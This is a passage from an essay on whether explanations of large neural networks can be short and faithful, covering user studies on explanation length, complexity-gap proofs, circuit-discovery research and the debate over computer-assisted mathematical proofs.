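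In the last study, a complex event had mixed results, such as a university rising in the rankings while something else went badly. A simple event was all good or all bad.

The differences are small but consistent. When people rated others' explanations of simple events, their satisfaction kept rising as the explanations became more complex, though more slowly than for complex events. This doesn't support a strict form of complexity matching, under which satisfaction should have fallen once an explanation became too complex. Lim and Oppenheimer call the result "modest support" and suggest that people generally like complexity but also prefer explanations that match the complexity of the event.

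A simpler interpretation is that people may just want an explanation to cover everything that needs explaining, which usually takes more words when there is more to explain. There is more to explain about a university with three successes than about a university with one, and a mixed record raises the further question of why some things went well while others went badly.

On either interpretation, we would expect people to want a short answer to why the network graded one mammogram as "dense", and a longer answer to how it grades mammograms in general. But the first question may have no answer that is both short and true. We can also learn little from the studies about very large explanations, because the explanations participants wrote were about 30 words long and usually gave one or two causes. Lim and Oppenheimer mention a closer comparison but didn't test it. A play-by-play account of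 a lost Super Bowl is believable, but they think it would leave fans unsatisfied because it doesn't identify the larger reasons for the defeat.

### Working through an explanation

Some earlier experiments on machine learning measured what people could do with a model rather than how much they liked it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, compared a model that predicts apartment prices from two features with one that uses eight. Some participants could see how the model combined the features, while others saw only its predictions. The two models performed about equally well. The two-feature model came closer to the actual price for seven of the twelve test apartments for which the researchers list an error.

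Participants who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. So being able to work through a small model doesn't necessarily help people judge when it is wrong.

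In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues varied the length and structure of explanations made of rules. People used the rules to work out a system's answer, to check a suggested answer, or to say whether changing the input would make that answer wrong. Longer sets of rules generally slowed them down. Rules that relied on newly defined concepts were harder to use than rules that repeated the same variable, so explanations of equal length may not be equally easy to use.

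*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) tested how well people could tell whether a question-answering program was right, with 75 people in each condition. Longer explanations helped more than concise ones when people read them on a screen, but less when people heard them. This is probably because readers can go back to an earlier sentence, while listeners have to remember it.

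Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, can run to many pages. It is part of the model's output, not a record of the network's internal calculations. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they look for errors in these texts. Several complained that the texts were too long and had no summary. They also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself. Some checked the initial plan, while others focused on key assumptions or passages where the model repeated itself.

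Readers seem to find shorter text easier to interpret. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), they rated summaries of reasoning by the language model DeepSeek R1, and explanations written afterwards, as easier to interpret than the reasoning itself. But these ratings don't measure comprehension, and a summary may omit the step where the reasoning went wrong.

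*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict the answers of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to follow-up questions, with and without the model's own explanation. The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With so few participants, such a small gain could be due to chance. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's what-if standard, these people understood the model little better with the explanations than without them.

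### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether length itself affects confidence. They had three language models, all now old, answer multiple-choice or trivia questions and write explanations of three lengths. They then asked 179 people to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants could read the explanations but couldn't see the probability the model had assigned to its answer. The models got between 50 and 63 per cent of the questions right.

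Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This may be a habit from ordinary conversation, where a person who can say a lot about a question often knows the subject. Length is a poor guide with language models because they can write as much about a wrong answer as about a right one. A small change in content was more useful than extra length, as people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations opened with wording that matched the model's own level of confidence.

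Other recent experiments show a similar problem, though they don't isolate length because they compare an explanation with none. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation and no sources, only 17.2 per cent of participants' own answers were correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also read a persuasive or story-like explanation. Those who read explanations relied on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall.

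Even an explanation of the right size has no effect on people who don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) presented the reasons for an AI's suggestion as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a longer text. The researchers were surprised that participants often spent very little time on the explanations and sometimes clearly didn't look at them in detail.

Length is also difficult to test on its own, because a longer explanation usually contains something that a shorter one lacks. This problem arose in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), which tested whether explanations could lead people to choose more sustainable options. Explanations that described a benefit or mentioned what other people choose were longer than the rest, but differences in word count did not predict people's choices. The researchers chose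 not to correct their main results for length, because the extra words described the benefit or the other people. To change only the length, an experimenter would have to add words that carry no information, and people's reactions to such padding wouldn't show how they would respond to a long explanation in which everything matters.

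## Whether a large network has a short and faithful explanation

If every network had a short account that agreed with what the network computes, much of the dispute about size would no longer matter. Philosophers could still disagree about whether 11 million weights explain a mammogram's grade, but a hospital could give its doctors the short account and ignore the disagreement. Nobody has shown that such accounts always exist. Computer scientists have proved some limits on how short an exact account can be, and have measured how much of a network they need to keep to reproduce one of its behaviours.

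### What a shorter account must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a network as a function *f* and an explanation of it as another function *g*, which also gives an output for every input. Rao measures the size of a function by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. This is a form of description length, with a programming language as the fixed language. The Complexity Gap Theorem then states:

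If K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*, there is at least one input *x* for which *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The number *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input. Then *g* and *f* would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. That program has K(*g*) bits, so the shortest program for *f* can't have more. But we assumed that K(*g*) was smaller than K(*f*), which is a contradiction. (The proof doesn't need the constant. It matters only if someone writes the account in a different language from the program for the network, because a translator between the two languages takes up some space.)

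The theorem compares an account with the shortest program for the network's function. ResNet-18 fits in 44.7 megabytes, so its shortest program has at most about 358 million bits, plus a little for the instructions that run the network. That program could be far shorter, just as one rule replaced a long list of sums in the network that learned modular addition. No general method can calculate K, the length of the shortest program, so we can't use the theorem to find out whether the breast-density network has a short exact account.

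Most functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their outputs. For example, a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so its table takes that many bits. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. But trained networks are not typical functions. A table of ResNet-18's answers to every possible picture would be vastly longer than the network's file, so the file is already a very short description of what the network does.

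A shorter account may also be wrong only about inputs that don't occur in practice. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article about Rao's result, gives the example of a network that classifies retinal scans. The network may respond in complicated ways to combinations of measurements that no real eye could produce. A simpler account could ignore these responses and still be right about every patient. The article warns that a new group of patients or a new scanner could change the inputs and make a reliable account misleading.

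In the retina example, a simpler account has zero average error over real scans if it differs from the network only on scans that nobody will ever take. Rao is therefore mistaken in claiming that a simpler account must have some average error even when certain inputs never occur.

Accounts of a network's behaviour near a single input can also be short. In the nine-parameter network, moving the inputs a small distance changes the output by at most about 1.4 times that distance, so the statement "the output is 1" is accurate to within 0.1 for every input within 0.07 of (0, 1). Rao proves a result of this kind for any function whose output can't change too quickly. Rao also claims that accounts of larger neighbourhoods stay short, but the proof divides the neighbourhood into pieces and doesn't count the space needed to store a value for each piece.

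The newsletter applies Rao's work to regulation and suggests that several sets of rules require something impossible. One is the European Union's AI Act, which requires certain systems to be transparent enough for their users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". But users can do that with an explanation that is occasionally wrong, if they know roughly how often and where it is wrong. Only a rule that required a simple explanation with no errors on any input would conflict with the theorem.

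### Whether an inexact account can still explain

Rudin had made the same point informally in 2019, when she wrote that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed perfectly with the original model, she argued, it would equal the model, and we could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. She concluded that people who make important decisions should use models simple enough to understand from the start.

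Her argument works against explanations that compute something simpler than the model does, but not against an exact restatement, such as the rule that gives the nine-parameter network's output from the sum of its inputs. Although we could discard that network and keep the rule, this doesn't make the rule a bad explanation of what the network did.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher defends inexact explanations by comparing them to idealised models in science, which misrepresent things on purpose and still help us understand them. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space. This is false, but the error makes no noticeable difference to the calculated pressure in a bicycle tyre, and ignoring the molecules' size makes it easier to see how pressure depends on temperature. A decision tree that imitates a network could help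 in the same way by leaving out complications that rarely affect the result.

The comparison supports some inexact accounts better than others. Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, for instance at very high pressures, and why. A doctor with a decision tree that matches a network 90 per cent of the time usually can't tell whether it matches for a particular patient. The tree may still teach the doctor how the network generally works, which is what Fleisher's argument requires. But Rudin's worry still applies to a patient who wants to contest a particular grade, because that patient needs an account that is right about that grade.

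### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

We can judge an inexact account better if we know how often it is wrong. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network makes such an error rate easier to prove. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible inputs right.

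The researchers first worked out how the networks do this. Each network has a single *attention head*, a component that weights each number in the input and combines information from them according to those weights. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, then 50 gets more than three times as much weight as 49, and the smaller numbers usually get almost none. The head then copies the numbers according to their weights, so 50 gets the highest score.

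Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into proofs that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. The longest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one relies on the fact that the attention head averages. If a network is right about certain sequences containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the sequences that mix them, so the proof doesn't need to check the mixtures. Even shorter proofs group many cases together and assume the worst about each group.

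| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the cases and assume the worst | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding how the network works made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter weakened the guarantee by 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length but give very different guarantees, so length alone doesn't determine the guarantee. A given type of proof also gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the proof's simplifying assumptions more closely. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* recommends such proofs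 as a test of whether a mechanistic explanation is both accurate and simple.

However, an explanation can be right even when the guarantee based on it is weak. The short statement "The network outputs the largest number" is right 99.92 per cent of the time, even if a two-million-step proof guarantees only 70 per cent. We could quickly measure its accuracy by trying 10,000 random inputs, normally to within a tenth of a percentage point, but proving it takes a long time.

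The remaining 0.08 per cent amounts to about 13,000 inputs. Listing each of them with the network's wrong answer would take about 50 kilobytes, while the network's 8,320 parameters fit in about 33 kilobytes at the usual precision. Unless the exceptions follow a pattern of their own, the short rule with this list added would be longer than the network's file.

Gross and colleagues struggled most with small errors that combine. A simple approximation of one part of the network may be nearly right, but a proof that approximates several parts has to allow for all their errors adding up. In practice the errors mostly cancel out. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason for this that people could follow. If so, some facts about a network's reliability may have only long explanations, even when a short rule describes what the network does.

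### Networks trained to have few connections

The way a network is trained also affects how long an explanation of it has to be. In an experiment at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained networks on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers.

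For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task on its own. They removed a unit by fixing its output at its average value, so that it no longer responded to the input. They kept removing units as long as the rest of the network met a set standard, roughly the performance of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent. The circuits in the sparse networks had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

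One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records which kind it was. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its kind. These steps are enough to do the task almost perfectly. When the researchers removed only this circuit from the network, performance fell sharply, which is evidence that the network uses it.

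Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. In a very long list, the average includes so many other symbols that the signal becomes weak, so one can predict that the network should wrongly close a nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full network makes this mistake, and that ordinary networks of similar ability make it too. This short explanation passed the what-if test that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski proposed, and it revealed a mistake that the researchers could easily have missed by looking at typical inputs.

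The sixteenfold difference suggests that the task alone doesn't determine how long an explanation has to be. Two networks can predict code equally well, yet one may use a much larger circuit for the same task. But part of the difference could come from the search method, which doesn't always find the smallest circuit. The researchers had to remove some useless units by hand, and the method may work better on sparse networks.

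*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse networks, but not in the ordinary networks it examined. A weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation of its role in one task may not cover its role in another.

Sparse networks need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if all goes well, and they acknowledge that such models may do some things in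 ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Circuits in ordinary language models

Most language models are not sparse in this way. To find a circuit in one, researchers usually draw the model as a diagram of components and connections, and look for a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour. Many of them measure faithfulness with a formula like the one in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026):

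faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupt)) ÷ (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupt))

Here *m* is the margin by which the model scores the right answer above a wrong one. The clean margin comes from the original prompt, and the corrupt margin from a prompt altered to push the model towards the wrong answer. To get the circuit margin, the researchers run the altered prompt but give the circuit's connections the values they had for the original prompt. If the clean margin is 4, the corrupt margin is −4 and the circuit margin is 2.8, the circuit restores 6.8 of the 8-point difference, so its faithfulness is 85 per cent.

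The animacy study accepts the smallest circuit it finds with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. This threshold is mathematically arbitrary, and the choice can matter a good deal. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) examined a common test in which a model must continue a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". The model has 32,491 connections between its components. Beyond a faithfulness of 85 to 90 per cent, adding connections to the circuit helped very little, so getting close to 100 per cent took a much larger circuit. In a second model, which the researchers had trained to resist misleading inputs, faithfulness kept rising steeply over the same range as connections were added. So the size of a circuit means little unless we also know how faithful it has to be.

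Studies also differ in whether they report a circuit's size as a share of the network or as a number of connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared five language models from the Pythia family. In the smallest, with 70 million parameters, the circuits for one task used 29 to 32 per cent of the connections. In the largest, with 1.4 billion, they used only 2.5 to 3.2 per cent and kept between 83 and 94 per cent of the full model's accuracy. The smaller share does not show that larger models have simpler explanations, because larger models also have many more connections. If we count them as in the test with Anna and Ben, the smallest model has about 3,600 and the largest about 231,000, so the circuits would have grown from about 1,100 connections to about 6,600.

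The circuits in the larger Pythia models were also worse at matching the full model's probabilities for all possible next words. A circuit can therefore give the same answer as the full model but match its other probabilities less closely.

Circuits in larger models can have too many connections for anyone to read. *GKnow* (2026) looked for circuits that handle facts and stereotypes about gender in models with seven and eight billion parameters, aiming to keep at least 80 per cent of the original performance. It tried circuit sizes in steps of 10,000 connections. Ten thousand connections are less than 1 per cent of the model's total, but studying them at one a minute for eight hours a day would take three weeks. Each connection also joins whole components, which contain many weights.

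Some behaviour seems to depend on many parts of a network. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) investigated how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's margin in favour of the right answer, while a random set of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads at all, so the heads in the circuit do matter. But an enlarged circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model. If faithfulness means agreement with the model, this is a mismatch too, because the circuit leaves out whatever lowers the model's performance. The paper acknowledges that its account departs from the idea of a small circuit.

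A search may also miss a small, faithful circuit because of its method, so a failed search doesn't show that none exists. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested a method that kept 5 per cent of the connections in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for the kind of task in which the model has to name Anna. For several versions of the task, the faithfulness was below zero, meaning that the circuit moved the model further towards the wrong name than the altered prompt already had. But the study of Anna and Ben, which used a related method with no fixed limit on size, found circuits for the same task with a faithfulness above 85 per cent.

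### Finding the smallest circuit

To be sure that a circuit is the smallest, researchers would have to rule out every smaller one. The model in the test with Anna and Ben has 156 components, so there are about 9 × 10^46 possible selections, and far more if we select individual connections. A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. There are also a huge number of ways to arrange 156 books on a shelf, but we can alphabetize them quickly because we don't have to try every arrangement.

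Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of the circuit problem probably have no such shortcut. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks like the nine-parameter one but of any size. They proved that for many natural questions about circuits, including how to find the smallest one that works, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. In many cases, accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't help, though some less ambitious questions are easier.

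These results are about worst cases. Trained networks may be easier, since training might give them a structure that a search can exploit. The results also concern how hard it is to find a small circuit, so they aren't evidence that none exists. But because a search can miss a smaller circuit, the size that a study reports is only an upper limit on the smallest possible size, unless someone proves that no smaller circuit would work.

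### When several circuits fit

The search may also find more than one explanation. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this with networks that computed simple logical functions like exclusive or and were small enough for them to list all the candidate explanations. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) suggests that this may be the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because the result can depend on how researchers do the analysis.

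The nine-parameter network can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose its inputs are always 0 or 1 and a program reports "yes" whenever the output is above one half. On one interpretation, the first hidden unit detects whether at least one input is 1, and the second detects whether both are. On the other, the first unit counts how many inputs are 1. Both interpretations give the right answer in all four cases. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 − 2 = −1 on the first interpretation and 2 − 2 = 0 on the second, so the program reports "no" either way.

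We can tell them apart by looking inside the network. When both inputs are 1, the first hidden unit's value is 2, so it counts the inputs that are 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* only if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The counting account meets both standards, but many accounts meet only the first. A circuit can fail the second even though all its parts belong to the network, because removing the rest of the network or holding it fixed may change the values those parts take.

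Still, the stricter standard may leave more than one account. Just as two units can each be enough to keep a mammogram's grade at "dense", a network can contain two separate circuits that each produce the right answer. Describing only one would be correct but incomplete, while describing both would be more accurate but longer. The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that different circuits may sometimes be versions of the same mechanism, in which case one description could cover them all.

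The existence of several circuits that explain the same behaviour is a bigger problem for some purposes than for others. An engineer who only wants to predict a network's answers can use any circuit that predicts them well. But if the engineer wants to stop a behaviour by disabling the circuit responsible, an undiscovered second circuit could keep the behaviour going.

### Whether anyone can summarise a terabyte

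The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal parts, will work for the largest models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that the weights of such models take up terabytes, while people can work comfortably with only about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A summary of that length would be about a billion times shorter than the model. If such a summary were possible, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.

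This is close to Rao's theorem in everyday language, and like the theorem it applies only to a summary that reproduces everything the model does. A paragraph can explain how to find an article in an encyclopaedia, even though it can't hold everything the encyclopaedia contains. Similarly, a short account of how a model closes quotation marks can't replace the model, because the model does many other things.

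Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument about exceptions. They write that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that mistakes in those cases are often dangerous. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are a small example, since listing a few exceptions could take more space than the network itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind's researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to handle one task, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

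Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful because they see explanation as a form of compression. A short equation and the starting conditions can replace a year of recorded positions of a swinging pendulum, because the positions follow a pattern. A network that performs well on new examples must also have picked up patterns, or it could only repeat what it had memorised. They infer that such a network contains structure that researchers can extract and describe more briefly. They add that brevity isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but doesn't make the document easier to understand.

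A network's success with new examples makes it likely that there is something to explain, but we can't infer from it how long the explanation will be. A network that has learned patterns is shorter than a list of everything it could output, but it may still be much too long for a person. Someone who learns a foreign language also learns patterns, yet a full description of its grammar and vocabulary fills several books.

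Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this gap and fill it with a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its weak form, most of the important behaviour of certain intelligent systems is understandable to humans. In its strong form, all of it is, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The conjecture would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could never grasp however well someone explained them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form and leave it to others to define which systems the principle covers, and nobody could test it at present.

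The experiments support each side on different points. The results on small transformers support Ayonrinde and Jaburi, since researchers found the method that a network had learned and used it to make proofs millions of times shorter. The bracket circuit also supports them, and it counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's statement that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Gao and colleagues published the circuit six months after that statement, and it correctly predicted a mistake in ordinary networks as well as sparse ones. But all these networks are tiny compared with the models behind current chatbots, and the tasks are simple.

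Some evidence supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Sparse networks are expensive to train, circuits for single tasks can contain thousands of connections, and circuits grow when researchers try to capture the last 10 or 15 per cent of faithfulness. This does not prove that large models have no short explanations, but it suggests that a nearly complete account of even one behaviour will probably be long, at least if it describes the behaviour in terms of components and connections.

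Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some short explanations. They recommend starting from a higher level, as meteorologists do when they study fronts and pressure systems instead of single molecules. In their preferred method, *representation engineering*, researchers look for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to something such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Such an account can be short because it leaves out how the individual units produce the pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that higher-level explanations may be hard to derive from low-level ones, just as it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a short account of a large model can also show, step by step, how its parts produce what it does.

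## Whether an explanation that nobody can read is still an explanation

The only step-by-step account of how a very large model's parts produce an output may be too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians have argued about a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. A proof isn't the same as an explanation, but both can be too long to read, and several of the arguments about neural networks first came up in that debate.

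### A proof that nobody could check by hand

As Appel and Haken recount, Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether four colours are enough for every map, and the question stayed open for 124 years. In their proof, they suppose that some maps need five colours and consider the smallest of them. Certain arrangements of regions can't occur in such a map. For example, suppose it had a region with only three neighbours. If we shrink that region to a point, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for the missing region, so the original map didn't need five colours. Mathematicians call an arrangement *reducible* if they can rule it out in this way.

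The proof also needs an *unavoidable set*, a list of arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them. If every arrangement on the list is reducible, no smallest map needing five colours can exist, so no map needs five. The historian of mathematics Robin Wilson describes slow progress on both parts. Mathematicians knew early on that regions with two, three or four neighbours are reducible, which left the regions with five. Appel and Haken needed a list of well over a thousand arrangements. Published counts, including 1,936 and 1,476, differ because Appel and Haken kept finding arrangements they could drop. Their computer took more than a thousand hours to show that the arrangements were reducible.

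In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. No one had checked the computer's part this way, so people who accept the theorem rely on evidence that the machine and its program worked properly, as physicists rely on their instruments. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians who come to trust a mathematical genius called Simon and start writing "Simon says" in place of steps that are too long for anyone else to follow. He thought appealing to a computer was the same kind of move, even if we have better evidence about computers than the Martians had about Simon.

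Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused whether something is a proof with whether we can tell that it is one. We want proofs to be surveyable so that we can find mistakes in them. If we find another way to detect mistakes, we have changed how we check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

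Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on her memory of the early lines and on her eyesight to read her notes, yet nobody says that the theorem rests on evidence about her memory or her eyes. Burge thought we are similarly entitled to accept another person's word or a computer's output unless we have a reason for doubt. Knowledge gained through a computer can then still be *a priori*, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on experience. Swart (1980) had already defended the view that all mathematical truths are a priori, however we arrive at them, although he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Burge's reply is weakest in its exception for doubt, because once we know that programs contain errors, it is natural to ask for evidence that the program we relied on ran correctly.

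Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered the debate, and argue that using it differently would dissolve some of the supposed problems.

### Two hundred terabytes

The four-colour proof is short by later standards. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) settled a question about triples such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. The question was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers is 2,356 digits long, so a computer program had to rule out enormous groups of colourings at once. It ran on 800 processor cores for about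 two days and produced a proof that takes up almost 200 terabytes.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a program that its developers had proved correct checked a reconstructed version of the proof, which had a million cases. The program needed 12 minutes to confirm that the cases covered every possibility, and 2,608 days of computing time to confirm that each case was impossible. In the detailed format used for the check, the proof filled 389 terabytes, but the program never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, so it held only a tiny part of the proof at any time.

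The size of this proof depends on how it is measured. It has an enormous number of steps, but Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it. Its description length is therefore less than a two-thousandth of its full length, and possibly far less, since a short program found the proof.

### Showing that and showing why

Teller and Burge defend the claim that a computer can show *that* a theorem is true, which is separate from whether it shows *why*. Robin Thomas helped find a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem, with 633 arrangements, that still needs a computer. Even so, he wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

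The philosopher Marc Lange has argued that a proof that just checks every case generally doesn't explain its theorem. One of his examples uses a calculator keypad, which has 7, 8 and 9 in the top row, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle and 1, 2 and 3 below. If you type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal and then the same digits backwards, as in 123321 or 147741, the number you get is always divisible by 37. We can prove this by dividing each of the sixteen such numbers by 37, but the result still looks like a coincidence.

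A better proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

1,221 × (91*a* + 10*d*),

and 1,221 is 33 times 37. This covers all sixteen numbers together and identifies what they have in common.

Both proofs are short enough for anyone to survey, but only the algebra explains the result. The list of sixteen divisions fails to explain it because it gives no reason common to all sixteen cases, not because of its length. Making the algebra longer wouldn't stop it from explaining the result. If we broke it down into the tiny logical steps that a computer needs, it might run to hundreds of lines and become tedious to read, but it would still depend on the even spacing of the digits.

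Sometimes there is no deeper explanation to find. The thirteenth digit of π is 9, and so is the thirteenth digit of *e*, the base of natural logarithms. We can prove this by calculating both digits, and nobody expects a deeper connection. If 7,825 has no special significance either, going through the million cases leaves out nothing that a better proof could have supplied. A general argument that every colouring must fail *somewhere* would still be more illuminating, even if it never mentioned 7,825.

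A unificationist might object that the cases in the four-colour proof have something in common, because the computer rules out each arrangement by the same kind of argument. This is one pattern by Kitcher's way of counting, with many ways of filling in the blanks. But the sixteen divisions by 37 also follow a single pattern, so counting patterns doesn't seem to separate the proof that explains from the one that doesn't. A unificationist who agrees with Lange about the keypad therefore needs another test.

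Lange's point applies to only some questions about neural networks. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without explaining why, as with the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. But the derivation of one mammogram's grade isn't a proof by cases, because there is only one case. Lange's point does apply when a doctor asks why the network graded a thousand different mammograms as "dense" and gets a thousand separate calculations that give no common reason.

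### Correct proofs that nobody understands

By 2026, AI systems were writing proofs faster than people could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

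Around 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. A Lean proof spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. OpenAI warned that some of the results without such a proof could contain issues, and Buzzard reports that it has since retracted three of those papers because of a sign error. It also revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

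A more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no written proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct and looked forward to work by others that would "help explain the new ideas". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Terence Tao ranked the proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November.

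This case separates truth from explanation more clearly than the four-colour theorem did. In 1976, people who disliked the use of a computer in the proof could wonder whether it had made a mistake. Here the experts were almost certain that the theorem was true but couldn't say why.

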